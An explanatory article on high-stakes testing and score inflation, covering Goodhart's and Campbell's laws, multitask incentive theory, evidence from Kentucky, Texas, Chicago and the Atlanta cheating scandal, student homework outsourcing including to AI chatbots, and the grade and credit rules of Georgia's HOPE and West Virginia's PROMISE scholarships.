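# High-stakes tests, scholarships and learning: whether students chase scores instead, and what this predicts about new learning tools

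## How rewards for scores can separate scores from learning

A high-stakes test is a test whose result decides something valuable, such as a school place, a scholarship, or the standing of a teacher or school. Governments, schools and employers rely on such tests because they care about learning but cannot observe it directly, so they use scores as a proxy. Rewarding scores gives students a reason to study, which is usually the intention. It also gives students, parents and teachers a reason to raise scores in other ways, some of which involve little or no learning.

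Economists and education researchers have studied the consequences of rewarding scores in many settings: school accountability tests, merit scholarships, prizes for exam results, private tutoring, bribery, online homework and, most recently, homework written by AI chatbots. In each setting, one can ask whether scores rose and whether learning did too. When scores rise more than students' knowledge of the subject, researchers call this score inflation, and they have measured it in American school accountability tests.

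### A score is a sample

Daniel Koretz, a Harvard professor who studies educational testing, explains the root of the problem with an imaginary vocabulary test in *Measuring Up* (2008). A magazine publisher wants to hire interns with large vocabularies. A typical high school student knows about 11,000 root words, according to a retelling of the example in Education Week (2008), but the test has room for perhaps 40, so the publisher has to choose a sample. Words that everyone knows ("bath") or almost nobody knows ("vilipend") are useless because they don't distinguish one applicant from another. Forty words of middling difficulty, such as "feckless", give a reasonable estimate of who has the larger vocabulary. The publisher cares about those 40 words only as evidence about the other 10,960.

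Now suppose someone gets the list and teaches every applicant the 40 meanings on the way to the test. Most of them score well, and an applicant who paid attention to the lesson outscores one who has a larger vocabulary but didn't pay attention. The applicants have learned 40 words, but their scores are no longer evidence of how many other words they know. Koretz stresses that the problem came entirely from the way people prepared, not from a flaw in the test.

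A test of a year's mathematics has the same structure. In a separate Education Week piece (2008), Koretz compares such a test to a political poll, where using a small sample does little harm when the stakes are low. A thousand voters can represent a country as long as nobody treats them differently from other voters. A party that knew their names could visit each of them, win the poll and still lose the election. Students and teachers are often in a similar position, since past papers show them which parts of a subject the test tends to cover.

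For the same reason, a test's good record before rewards were attached to it is weak evidence that it will measure learning well afterward. *Educational Measurement Fifth Edition Chapter 16* (2026), part of a reference work for testing specialists, credits Koretz and Hamilton with convincingly demonstrating that evidence from low-stakes conditions is inadequate to support using tests for accountability. Tests also leave out some of what schools aim to develop. Koretz's examples include the motivation to learn and the inclination to apply school learning to real situations.

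### Why a certificate has value apart from learning

Students have reason to exploit the gap between scores and learning mainly because scores and certificates bring opportunities as well as reflecting knowledge. Michael Spence, an American economist, showed in 1973 that a certificate could be worth getting even if the schooling behind it taught nothing useful.

His model has two kinds of worker, one producing goods worth 1 and the other goods worth 2, and employers cannot tell them apart at the interview. Schooling does not make either kind more productive, but it is harder for the less productive worker, for whom each unit has a cost of 1, compared with ½ for the more productive worker. Employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of schooling and 1 to everyone else. Reaching 1.5 units would cost the less productive worker 1.5 and leave him 0.5 of the higher wage, so he does better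 to skip schooling and take 1. The more productive worker would keep 1.25 after a cost of 0.75, so he completes the schooling and gets the certificate. Employers find that certificate holders do produce 2 and see no reason to change their policy. Any threshold between 1 and 2 gives the same result.

Economists call this signalling. Spence assumed that schooling teaches nothing, to isolate the effect. Real schooling presumably both teaches and signals, and economists still dispute how much it does of each. A student gains from the certificate whether or not she remembers the material a year later, so she has reason to look for the easiest way to get it. The certificate is informative only while it is harder for weaker candidates to earn than for stronger ones. If an official sells it to anyone for 0.2, both kinds of worker buy it. Employers then find that certificate holders produce 1.5 on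 average (if the two kinds are equally common) and stop paying them 2.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to lose its value once people are rewarded for raising it. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who had central banks in mind. According to a first-person account that a blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), central banks began to set targets for the quantity of money in the early 1970s to control inflation. Each tended to pick the measure of money that had been most stably related to national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdowns seemed worst for the measures the banks had chosen as targets.

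Goodhart stated the general principle at a conference in Sydney that year. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) give his original wording in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*: "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". The popular wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, writing in 1997 about audits of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." She used an exam result as her example, arguing that the more everyone expects an upper-second-class degree, the less it distinguishes one student from another.

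Goodhart meant the remark as a joke with some limited observation behind it. In an interview quoted in Radix UK's *Big data*, he later said he is better known for "a throwaway line in a speech" than for hundreds of more serious articles. Neither wording gives a mechanism or indicates how much a measure will deteriorate. The popular wording is also too strong in at least one respect. Education Next describes a case in which every school spends three weeks on test preparation. Because they all do it, the test may still rank students by achievement about as well as before. But the schools have spent three weeks of class time on activities that build few lasting skills, so a good ranking is weak evidence that a reward has done no harm.

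Donald Campbell, an American psychologist, reached a similar conclusion in the 1970s from studying social programmes. Campbell's law holds that the more people use a quantitative indicator to make social decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will distort the activity it is meant to monitor. Campbell wrote that achievement tests may well be valuable indicators when teachers aim at general competence, but that once scores become the goal of teaching, they "lose their value as indicators of educational status and distort the educational process". His clearest example was an experiment in Texarkana, where outside contractors taught struggling children and were paid according to each child's gain on a test. The contractors taught the answers to questions on the final test. They argued that they had achieved the agreed goal, which was a higher score on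 that one test.

Campbell's version is more useful for education because it covers two kinds of damage. Brookings' *The costs of misusing test-based accountability in schools*, a review of a later book by Koretz, distinguishes unwanted behavior from inflated scores. The three weeks of test preparation show how much unwanted behavior can occur even when the ranking remains accurate.

### When one task is measurable and another is not

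Economics provided a mechanism for both laws. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) studied an employer who wants a worker to do several things but can measure only some of them. Their leading example was a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drop curiosity, creative thinking and clear writing in favour of the basic skills on the test. Earlier models of incentives had only one task, so a bonus could only change how much people worked. With two tasks, a bonus for one also shifts attention to it from the other.

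Suppose a test measures basic skills without error and nothing measures higher-order thinking. The best bonus for a little more effort on basic skills is then

B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ ÷ C₂₂)

Here B₁ and B₂ are the values of a little more effort on the tested and untested skills. C₂₂ is the rate at which untested teaching becomes more burdensome as the teacher does more of it, and C₁₂ is how much extra work on tested skills adds to that burden. If the two kinds of teaching compete for the same hours, C₁₂ is positive, and the best bonus is smaller than the value of the tested skill. If the teacher has one pool of effort to divide and the untested task is essential, the best bonus is zero, and the employer should pay a fixed wage even if the test is perfectly accurate.

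The result depends on conditions that do not always hold. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that teachers will do a fair amount of work without a bonus because they take some pleasure in it. If teachers would do no work without one, a fixed wage would achieve nothing. Where practice in basic skills makes higher-order thinking easier to teach, C₁₂ is negative, and the case for rewarding test scores is stronger. The argument against high-stakes tests therefore depends on whether teaching tested material makes untested material harder or easier to teach, which may well differ between, say, early reading and university physics.

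Holmström (2018), in his Nobel lecture *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, notes that the distortions bonuses produce also appear when people have no explicit bonus but work to impress those who control their careers. Students mostly do not receive bonuses, but a student preparing for an admissions test is doing something very similar to these workers.

In an invented example, a student has 10 hours to study a subject. She spends *a* hours on the part that the test covers and *b* hours on the rest. Her learning is √a + √b and her score is √a. The square roots mean that she learns more from the first hours on each part than from later ones.

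| Hours on tested part | Hours on untested part | Score | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.83 | 4.24 |
| 9 | 1 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

The student learns most when she splits her 10 hours of study evenly between the tested and untested parts. Putting all 10 hours into the tested part instead raises her score by 41% but cuts her learning by 29%. Anyone who saw only the score would think she had improved a great deal.

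The trade gets worse as more hours are moved. Moving the first three hours raises the score by 26% and reduces learning by only 5%, which many people would accept. Moving the tenth hour adds 0.16 to the score and subtracts 0.84 from learning. On these numbers, mild pressure to score well does little damage to learning, but a contest in which the last fraction of a mark decides who gets a place does a lot.

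The example also holds study time fixed, which biases it against rewards, since a reward may well get the student to study longer. If she spends every hour on the tested part, she needs 20 hours to learn as much as she would from 10 hours split evenly. So unless the reward at least doubles her study time, she will learn less than before, even though her score is higher.

### The ways to raise a score

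Koretz sorts test preparation by teachers into seven types: working more effectively, teaching more, working harder, reallocation (shifting time towards what the test covers), alignment of lessons with the test, coaching, and cheating. He considers alignment another name for reallocation. Students can do the equivalent of each, and families with money or connections can also buy the result.

To find out whether a score gain reflects real learning, researchers use an audit test, a second test of the same subject with no reward attached. Real learning raises scores on any fair test of the subject, while most other ways of raising scores work only on the test that people prepared for.

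| Way to raise the score | Example | What an audit test finds |
|---|---|---|
| Real study | More hours, better teaching, harder work | A gain of similar size |
| Narrowed study | Skipping topics that rarely come up | A gain on the usual topics, none or a loss on the others |
| Test tricks | Eliminating wrong options in multiple choice | A smaller gain when the same topics come as open questions |
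| Choosing who sits the test | Keeping weak students away on the day | No gain once everyone sits it |
| Cheating | Copying, leaked questions, a teacher changing answers | No gain under independent supervision |
| Buying the result | A bribe for a mark or a school place | No gain, whatever the certificate says |

Koretz distinguishes narrowed study from test tricks, which are easy to confuse. Applicants who learned the 40 words do know those words, and only the conclusion about their wider vocabulary is wrong. But a student who solves equations by trying each of the four printed options knows less about equations than even her performance on those questions suggests. Neither practice is always bad. If a class is weak at basic algebra, its teacher should spend more time on it, and young children need a few minutes to learn to fill in a machine-readable answer sheet.

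Different audits detect different kinds of score gain. Giving students the same questions again under strict supervision will expose copying but miss narrowed study, since students who concentrated on the tested topics really can answer the questions. Detecting narrowed study requires questions on topics the original test neglected, and detecting test tricks requires a different format.

IZA World of Labor's *How manipulating test scores affects school accountability and student achievement* ranks controlled retests and randomly assigned outside monitors as the most convincing evidence of cheating. In Chicago, researchers retested classes whose teachers they suspected, along with randomly chosen classes, and the suspected classes scored far lower the second time. Statistical warning signs, such as a class getting hard questions right and easy ones wrong, are cheaper but seldom establish who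 changed the answers or why.

People also inflate scores without meaning any harm, and sometimes without expecting a reward. Until 2007, markers of England's national tests for children leaving primary school rechecked papers that fell up to three points short of a pass mark but not those just above it, which raised thousands of children to a pass. In Italy, local teachers supervise and mark the national primary school tests, and IZA World of Labor attributes part of the manipulation there to staff who are careless about the rules because nobody holds them to account. High stakes are therefore one of several causes of misleading scores, and a gap between scores on two tests does not by itself prove that a reward caused it.

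Students may not try on an audit test if they have nothing to gain from it, and Koretz lists motivation among the things an accurate score depends on. A low audit score may therefore mean that students learned little or that they didn't try. Comparing changes over several years helps if students' effort on the audit stays about the same, because constant low effort cannot explain why rewarded scores rise each year while audit scores stay flat.

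### Learners, score-maximisers and effort-savers

Besides knowledge or a high score, a student may just want to get the work over with. Teachers know this aim at least as well as the other two, and it leads to different behaviour.

A learner wants to know the subject and will spend time on parts of it that no test covers. A score-maximiser does whatever gives the highest final mark, and learns only where learning raises it. An effort-saver does the least work that meets the next deadline, even if that lowers the final mark. These types are simplified, and one person may be a learner in biology and an effort-saver in history.

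All three would use a source of finished answers differently, whether it is a solutions website, an older brother or an AI chatbot. The learner tries the problem first, then uses the source to check her answer or get past the step where she is stuck. The score-maximiser works out where marks come from, so he copies answers if homework counts for a lot and practises unaided if a closed-book exam (one without notes, devices or other help) decides the result. The effort-saver copies whenever copying is quicker and the risk is small.

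Having someone or something else produce the answers is homework outsourcing, and from the outside the effort-saver and the score-maximiser can look identical while they do it. A second invented example pulls them apart. A student who does his own work earns 75 on homework and 70 on a closed-book exam. If he outsources, his homework mark rises to 95, and his exam mark falls to 56 because he has had less practice. Let *w* be the share of the final mark that comes from homework. Outsourcing gains him 20 points on that share and loses him 14 on the rest, so it raises the final mark only if

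20w > 14(1 − w)

which means that *w* must exceed 41%. With homework at 60% of the mark, outsourcing lifts the total from 73 to 79.4, and a score-maximiser will do it. With homework at 20%, it drags the total down from 71 to 63.8. Where an entrance exam decides everything, it costs the full 14 points, which makes the outsourcing that researchers have observed before entrance exams in a Chinese county hard to put down to a wish for the highest score.

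When homework counts for less than 41% of the final mark, something other than chasing marks must explain outsourcing. If it counts for 20%, as before, a student who wants to save effort will outsource if the hours saved are worth more to him than the 7.2 marks he loses. An impatient student may care about marks and still outsource because the homework is due tomorrow and the exam is months away, but he would have to value an exam point at less than about 36% of a homework point. A third student may misjudge how much he has learned. After reading a clear solution and feeling that he understands it, he may expect to lose only 3 or 4 points in the exam. If he expects to lose fewer than 5, outsourcing seems to raise his mark, and he discovers his mistake when the exam results arrive.

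The homework mark has become useless as a measure of learning, since the student who knows less gets the 95. Rowe, in *We were measuring production difficulty, not learning*, argues that essays and similar assignments always had this weakness. They were accepted as evidence of learning because they were hard to produce without it, and AI has removed that difficulty. Rowe also dismisses handwritten and supervised exams as a misguided attempt to bring the difficulty back, which seems too sweeping. An exam is a small sample with all the faults that Koretz describes, but in the example the fall from 70 to 56 is the only sign that the student has learned less.

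The explanations also call for different remedies. Cutting homework from 60% of the mark to 20% would stop a score-maximiser from outsourcing it but would not discourage an effort-saver. A short closed-book quiz every Friday brings the consequences of outsourcing soon enough for an impatient student to care about them, and it shows a mistaken student what he does not know while he still has time to learn it. An effort-saver would probably study just enough to pass the quiz.

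## American school accountability tests

American states test nearly every child in public school each year and judge schools by the results. They also take part in the National Assessment of Educational Progress, which tests a sample of students and carries no reward or penalty for students, teachers or schools. Researchers can compare a state's gains on its own test with its gains on the national test, which makes American schools the best place to measure score inflation.

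### What states attached to scores, and for whom

At first, the tests had consequences for students. In the 1970s, states began to require students to pass a basic skills test to graduate from high school, and sometimes to move up to the next grade. At least 29 states had such a rule by the end of the decade, according to *Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education* (Ho and Polikoff, 2025). The rules were milder than they sounded because pass marks were low and students could retake the tests many times.

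In the 1990s states shifted the pressure onto schools. By 1999, 36 states had committed to publishing report cards on their schools, 16 could legally replace a failing school's staff, and 13 paid rewards to successful schools. The No Child Left Behind Act, which took effect in 2002, made sanctions compulsory nationwide. Each state chose its own tests in reading and mathematics and its own standard of "proficient", and had to raise the share of proficient students to 100% by 2014. A school failed if its students as a whole, or any sizeable group of them, missed that year's target in either subject. These groups included poor students, disabled students and each racial group.

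A school that kept failing first got a public label, then had to let students transfer, and then had to offer them extra tutoring. Finally, the state could take it over or close it. To stop schools from keeping weak students at home on test day, a trick described earlier, Congress required 95% of each group to take the test. The federal law set no penalties for students who failed. Some states and cities did, but for most children under about 14, the test mattered far more to their teachers than to them.

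Schools could also meet a target without reaching the stated proficiency rate. Under a rule called Safe Harbor, it was enough for the share of students below proficient to fall by a tenth in a year. Ho and Polikoff give the example of a school with 100 students, 50 of them proficient, and a target of 75. Under Safe Harbor, it needed only five more proficient students, and a statistical allowance in California cut that to two. Such a school had good reason to look for the two students closest to proficiency. In *Left Behind by Design*, Neal and Schanzenbach looked for signs of such targeting in Chicago fifth graders' scores. They found gains in the middle of the range but not among the weakest students, who had little chance of passing soon.

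Congress replaced the No Child Left Behind Act in 2015 with the Every Student Succeeds Act. States must still test students in reading and mathematics every year from grades 3 to 8 and once in high school, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Basic Concepts and Technical Considerations in Educational Assessment*. But sanctions now apply mainly to high schools with low graduation rates and the lowest-scoring 5% of schools, and Ho and Polikoff judge that far fewer schools face serious pressure than before.

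### A district that changed its test

People were suspicious of rising scores before the federal law was passed. In the late 1980s John Cannell, a doctor, noticed that almost every state reported scores above the national average. This was partly because publishers compared current students with a sample tested years earlier. It was harder to establish whether schools were also teaching to the particular test.

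*The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement* (Koretz, Linn and colleagues, 1991) studied a large, poor urban district where a change of tests created a natural experiment. The district used one commercial multiple-choice test until 1986, then switched to another of much the same format. In 1990, after teachers had spent four years getting used to the new test, the researchers gave the old one to 840 third graders in 36 schools. The scores below are in grade equivalents, where 3.7 is the national median for the spring of third grade and 0.1 is one month of a ten-month school year.

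| Year | Test | Mathematics score of the median school |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Old test, in official use | 4.25 |
| 1987 | New test, first year | 3.7 |
| 1990 | New test, fourth year | 4.3 |
| 1990 | Old test, given by the researchers | 3.8 |

The district's official mathematics results dropped in 1987 and then recovered by six months. On the old test, however, scores were about four months lower in 1990 than in 1986. Measured against norms as recent as the new test's, the 1990 result on the old test was 3.7, six months below the official figure. Third graders in this district seem to have scored around 3.7 on whichever test their teachers had not been preparing them for.

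To check whether low effort explained the gap, Koretz and colleagues gave another group a second version of the district's new test, also with nothing at stake, a few weeks after the official one. Scores on the two versions differed by no more than a month. Practice on the official test may have hidden a small drop in effort, but probably not enough to explain a six-month gap. The researchers also wrote their own test of the same content, with some open-ended questions, and used results from two other districts to adjust for its greater difficulty. Students scored seven months lower on it in mathematics and three months lower in reading.

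The reading results were less clear. The median school's reading score fell by eight months when the new test arrived and had regained only one month by 1990, so there was little gain that could have been inflated. In 1990 the median school did about equally well on both reading tests.

Phelps, in *Source of Lake Wobegon*, finds the evidence for inflation through test preparation thin, partly because it relies on this one study of an unidentified district with unidentified tests. He gives more weight to deliberate cheating by educators. The anonymity is a weakness because nobody can repeat the study, but the district agreed to take part only on that condition, and another district withdrew weeks before testing for fear of exposure. Research on named states soon made this weakness less important.

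### Kentucky and Texas

Kentucky introduced a new state test in 1992 and promised cash to the staff of schools that improved. The state included a good deal of written work in its assessment, hoping that teaching to the test would mean teaching well. RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores*, by Koretz and Barron (1998), compared the state results with Kentucky's results on the national test. In fourth-grade reading, scores on the state test rose by about three-quarters of a standard deviation (SD, a measure of how spread out scores are) in two years, a very large gain, while scores on the national test did not rise at all. In fourth-grade mathematics, scores rose over four years by about 0.6 SD on the state test and about 0.17 SD on the national test.

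Kentucky teachers surveyed for *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996) attributed the early gains on the state test much more to test preparation and familiarity with the test than to any improvement in students' knowledge. Real improvement may have come later. Kentucky's fourth graders gained in reading on the national test between 1994 and 1998, and *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant* (Hoff, 1999) reports that the gain remained after a check on whether the state had excluded more disabled students from the sample.

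Texas mattered more, because its school ratings became a model for the federal law. Its students had to pass the state test to graduate from high school, and scores affected how teachers and principals were evaluated and, in some cases, paid. Scores rose so fast that people spoke of a Texas miracle. *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) found that fourth-grade reading scores on the state test rose by between 0.31 and 0.49 SD from 1994 to 1998, depending on the racial group. On the national test, the gains were 0.13 SD for white students and 0.15 SD for students of colour, similar to those in the rest of the country. In fourth-grade mathematics, Texas students gained between 0.25 and 0.43 SD on the national test, well above the national trend, but their state scores rose even more.

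The inflation also hid a persistent gap between black and white students. The gap was shrinking quickly on the state test, but on the national test it was about twice as large and growing slightly. Some of the apparent progress may have come from the state test being too easy, because students who already had nearly full marks could not pull further ahead.

Klein and colleagues also gave three other tests of science and mathematics to about 2,000 fifth graders in 20 Texas schools. Students who did well on the state test tended to do well on these too. But school averages on the state test had almost no relation to school averages on the other tests, with correlations between −0.07 and 0.21, where 1 would be perfect agreement. School averages on the other three tests were closely related to one another, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.88. One explanation is that schools differed a lot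 in how much they drilled students for the state test, which would change how schools ranked without changing how students ranked within each school. The 20 schools came from one part of Texas and were not a representative sample, and Klein and colleagues declined to generalise from them.

Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* contrasts this study with another RAND study from the same year, which found that Texas students did better on the national test than similar students elsewhere. The two findings are compatible, because Texas schools could be better than average and improving in mathematics while state test scores overstated how fast they were improving.

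### Chicago, where students could be held back

Chicago put direct pressure on children as well as schools. From 1996–97, students in grades 3, 6 and 8 had to reach a minimum score in reading and mathematics on the Iowa Test of Basic Skills, a commercial multiple-choice exam. Those who missed it went to summer school and retook the test, and most who failed again repeated the year. In autumn 1997 the city held back about 20% of its third graders. It also put 71 elementary schools on probation, and their staff feared for their jobs.

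The economist Brian Jacob had each student's results going back to 1990. In Education Next's *High Stakes in Chicago*, a plain-language summary of his research, he uses earlier trends and changes in the student population to predict what scores would have been. By 2000, actual scores were about 0.3 standard deviations above the prediction in mathematics and 0.2 above it in reading. Other Midwestern cities, whose scores had moved in step with Chicago's until 1996, showed no such rise.

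Chicago's students also took a state exam, which had no direct consequences for them. Over the decade, they improved about as much on it as on the Iowa test. This does not show that the Iowa gains were genuine, because the improvement on the state exam began before the new policy and did not speed up afterward in grades 3 and 6. It sped up somewhat among eighth graders, who had to pass the Iowa test to join their friends in high school. *Accountability, incentives and behavior* (Jacob, 2005), the published study, limits its finding of no gain from the policy on the state exam to younger students.

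Jacob then looked at individual questions on the Iowa test. Students improved by about 7 percentage points on questions about number concepts and computation, which made up much of the mathematics test, and by 4.3 points on problem-solving questions. In reading, they improved by about 5 points on every type of question. They also left fewer questions blank, which can raise scores when there is no penalty for a wrong guess, but guessing explained only a small part of the gains.

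Jacob objects to dismissing such gains as inflated. Koretz had written that better performance on the tested sample is of no interest unless it reflects mastery of the wider subject. Jacob replies that a child who has learned to add fractions has learned something worthwhile, even if her score on a different exam stays the same. He is right about what the child has gained, but her score, like those of the applicants taught 40 words, is still poor evidence of how well she knows the wider subject. The value of learning fractions also depends on what the class gave up to learn them. In the published study, Jacob attributes the gains to test-specific skills and greater student effort, and finds that teachers shifted time away from science and social studies. They also placed more students in special education and held some back before they reached a tested grade.

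### Teachers who changed the answers

Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt also used Chicago's records to look for cheating by teachers. In *Rotten Apples* (2003), they reasoned that a teacher who fills in or corrects answers after the test leaves two traces. First, her class makes a large gain one year and loses much of it the next, because the students never learned the material. Second, students of very different ability give identical answers to several questions in a row, because a teacher in a hurry tends to change the same block of answers on many sheets. In one class, 15 of 22 students gave the same correct answers to the same six consecutive questions.

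Neither unusual answer patterns nor a sudden jump and fall in scores proves much alone. A class may answer unusually because it learned one topic especially well, and its scores may jump and then fall because a poor teacher followed an excellent one. In most classes the two signs were unrelated, as expected if both were accidental. But among classes with the strangest answer sheets, the share with a sudden jump and fall rose steeply. Jacob and Levitt used this excess to estimate that serious cheating by teachers or administrators took place in at least 4 to 5% of elementary classrooms each year. The figure is a minimum because their method would miss a careful cheat who changed only a few scattered answers.

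Cheating became more common in low-scoring classrooms after Chicago raised the stakes, but it accounted for only a very small part of the city's overall gain in scores. Most of the gain came from things teachers could do openly, which counts against Phelps's view that deliberate cheating is the main explanation.

In Atlanta, cheating was far more common. The superintendent set yearly score targets, and principals who missed them risked losing their jobs. After a newspaper reported improbable gains, the state counted erasures on the 2009 answer sheets and found many classes with far more changes from wrong to right than chance could produce. In 2011, state investigators reported cheating in 44 of the 56 schools they examined and named 178 educators, including 38 principals. More than 80 of them confessed. Some had gathered at a colleague's house to correct students' answers. In 2015, a jury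 convicted 11 former employees of racketeering.

A 2015 study for the school district by Tim Sass and colleagues found that students whose answers had been changed later did worse in reading and English than similar students, by roughly a quarter to a half of a normal year's progress in middle school. The evidence for mathematics was mixed. A child who is wrongly given a passing score can miss the extra help that a failing score would have brought.

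### Evidence that students learned more

Inflated scores do not rule out real learning. To find out whether No Child Left Behind produced any, Thomas Dee and Brian Jacob (2011) used the national test, for which schools had little reason to prepare. The law applied to every state at the same time, so there was no unaffected group for comparison. But some states already rewarded or punished schools for their scores, so the law changed much less for them. Dee and Jacob used a form of difference-in-differences, comparing the change in score trends in states new to such consequences with the change in states that already had them.

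By 2007 the law had raised fourth-grade mathematics scores by about 0.23 SD in the states new to accountability, with gains among both weak and strong students. Eighth-grade mathematics scores also improved, mainly among low achievers. Fourth-grade reading did not improve, probably because families and other influences outside school affect reading more than they affect mathematics, so schools have less power to change it. Jacob gave the same explanation for a similar difference in Chicago.

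A gain on a second test could still fade, so David Deming, Sarah Cohodes and colleagues (2016) followed Texas high school students of the 1990s into college and work. Schools can't coach students for their earnings at 25, which makes earnings an unusually good check on whether score gains reflect learning. Texas rated schools by the pass rate of their lowest-scoring group and raised the minimum pass rate by five percentage points a year. A school could therefore be safe one year and at risk of a low rating the next without having changed, and the researchers could compare its students across those years.

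Students at schools in danger of the lowest rating did better on the tenth-grade mathematics test, took more mathematics courses and were more likely to graduate on time. They were also more likely to finish a four-year college, and at 25 they earned about 1% more. But schools close to earning the higher rating of "Recognized" placed more of their low-scoring students in special education, which kept those students' scores out of the rating. Low-scoring students at these schools were later less likely to finish college and earned less.

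The difference probably comes from how many failing students each school had. A school near the bottom has too many to exempt, so it has to teach them. A school close to a good rating may need to remove only a handful of low scores, and reclassifying a few students is easier than teaching them algebra. Results from Chicago offer some support for this explanation. Computation improved in all schools, but problem-solving improved mainly in the low-achieving ones, which faced the greatest danger.

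Consequences seem to matter too. Ho and Polikoff note early research in which states that only published report cards did not get the gains of states that attached consequences to them. Annika Bergbauer, Eric Hanushek and Ludger Woessmann (2018) used results from the international PISA test for more than two million students in 59 countries between 2000 and 2015 to study whether achievement changed after a country altered its use of tests. Achievement rose where countries expanded standardised tests that let outsiders compare schools or students, and comparisons between schools helped most where achievement had been low. Tests used only inside a school, and closer monitoring of teachers, had no such effect. PISA is close to an audit test, so score inflation is unlikely to explain the result. But countries that change their testing often change other things at the same time, and a comparison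 of 59 countries cannot fully separate the effects.

### How much of a gain was real

The most thorough recent comparison, *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026), matched state and national trends from 2009 to 2024, leaving out periods when a state changed its test and the years around the pandemic. State scores rose faster than national ones by about 0.05 SD every two years. Studies of selected states in the 1990s and early 2000s had found a gap of about 0.08 SD.

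The table shows their averages alongside the earlier results for Kentucky and Texas. The last column is the national gain divided by the state gain.

| Where and when | Gain on state test (SD) | Gain on national test (SD) | Share matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky, grade 4 reading, 1992–94 | About 0.75 | About 0 | None |
| Kentucky, grade 4 mathematics, 1992–96 | 0.6 | 0.17 | 28% |
| Texas, grade 4 reading, white students, 1994–98 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 42% |
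| All available states, grade 4 mathematics, per two years, 2009–24 | 0.075 | 0.034 | 45% |
| All available states, grade 8 mathematics, per two years, 2009–24 | 0.054 | 0.010 | 19% |
| All available states, grade 4 reading, per two years, 2009–24 | 0.053 | 0.007 | 13% |
| All available states, grade 8 reading, per two years, 2009–24 | 0.056 | 0.007 | 13% |

The shares are rough guides. They understate learning if a state taught worthwhile material that the national test leaves out, which is why Reardon and colleagues do not treat the whole gap as inflation. They also overstate the effect of accountability if scores would have risen without it, as reading scores did across the country while Texas was gaining.

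Given those cautions, a reasonable estimate is that a fifth to a half of a typical gain in mathematics was real, with the best results in the early grades. In reading, the real share was often close to zero and seldom above two-fifths. The type of pressure also mattered. Texas schools threatened with a failing rating taught weak students more, with benefits that lasted into adulthood, while schools that had the prospect of a good rating kept weak students' scores out of the ratings.

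States that improve faster on their own tests still tend to improve faster on the national one. Reardon and colleagues put the correlation between true state and national trends at 0.47 for the whole period and 0.61 since 2015, and it would be higher if state tests contain more error than they assumed. A sensible official would therefore discount a gain on the state test but not ignore it.

After the 2015 law relaxed the sanctions, state scores still outpaced national ones by 0.04 to 0.055 SD in each two-year period that the researchers could measure. Perhaps the remaining sanctions are enough to keep schools preparing for the test, or perhaps teachers get to know any test they see every year. Center for Assessment's *Reclaiming Accountability* (2026) traces many of the familiar complaints to flaws in how states designed their systems, which would suggest changing what the ratings reward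 as well as how severe the sanctions are. In Texas, for example, a school could improve its rating by moving a student off the list of those who counted toward it.

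## Merit scholarships in Georgia and West Virginia

School accountability tests put most of the pressure on teachers, while merit scholarships put it on students, who can lose thousands of dollars a year if their college grade average falls below a fixed minimum. Unlike children taking state tests, college students choose many of their own courses. A student can therefore raise her average by studying harder or by taking fewer, easier or more generously graded courses.

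Georgia introduced the HOPE scholarship in 1993 and paid for it from a state lottery. Until 2011, it gave students with a B average free tuition and fees and a book allowance at any public university in the state (Kreisman, Dynarski and colleagues, 2016, *The Effects of Financial Aid Loss on Student Persistence and Graduation*). West Virginia's PROMISE scholarship began in 2002. It required similar grades, but students also had to complete a certain number of credits each year.

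### The rules for keeping the money

American colleges convert grades to points, from 4 for an A down to 0 for an F, and average them to get a grade point average (GPA). A GPA of 3.0 is a B average. A semester course carries roughly one credit for each weekly hour of class, usually three or four in total. The table lists the original and current rules.

| | HOPE, 1990s | HOPE, 2026–27 | PROMISE, 2002 | PROMISE, now |
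|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPA needed | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.75 in the first year, then 3.0 | 2.75 |
| Credits needed each year | None | None at public colleges | 30 | 30 |
| When the state checks | After 45, 90 and 135 quarter credits | After 30, 60 and 90 semester credits, and each spring | Each year | Each year |
| Limit | 190 quarter credits | 127 semester credits | Four years | Eight semesters |
| After losing it | Can regain it at the next check | Can regain it once | Cannot regain it | Can regain it once |

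In the 1990s, a Georgia student could delay the first check of her grades by taking one course fewer than a full load in her first year. This guaranteed her another term of scholarship money, however bad her grades were. Georgia has since closed most of that loophole. Under the Georgia Student Finance Commission's *HOPE Scholarship Program at Public Institutions* (2026), a full-time student must have a 3.0 GPA at the end of every spring. She can still protect her GPA by withdrawing from a course she is doing badly in. According to GAfutures' student guide *Academic Eligibility in College*, withdrawn courses do not affect the GPA but count toward the 127-credit limit.

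To qualify for PROMISE, a student needs a 3.0 high school GPA and a score of 21 on the ACT or 1080 on the SAT, the two national college entrance tests, according to Marshall University's *Financial Aid Fact Sheet 2026 2027* (2025). The award is now worth up to $5,500 a year, according to the West Virginia Higher Education Policy Commission's *Deadlines approaching for Promise Scholarship, West Virginia Higher Education Grant Program*. Renewal requires 30 credits a year, according to the commission's *West Virginia Providing Real Opportunities for Maximizing In-State Student Excellence (PROMISE) Scholarship* (2024). Full-time students normally need only 12 credits a semester, so a student can be full-time all year and still finish six credits short. She can make them up in the summer, but PROMISE will not pay for that term.

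West Virginia law now gives students who lose the PROMISE scholarship one chance to regain it (West Virginia Legislature, *PROMISE Scholarship Program requirements; legislative rule*). CFWV's *Second Chance Promise Renewal* describes a student who completed 15 credits in the autumn and 14 in the spring. Under the original rules, missing one credit could end the scholarship permanently. Now she can earn the credit later and regain the award, but each term she spends catching up uses one of her eight semesters of eligibility.

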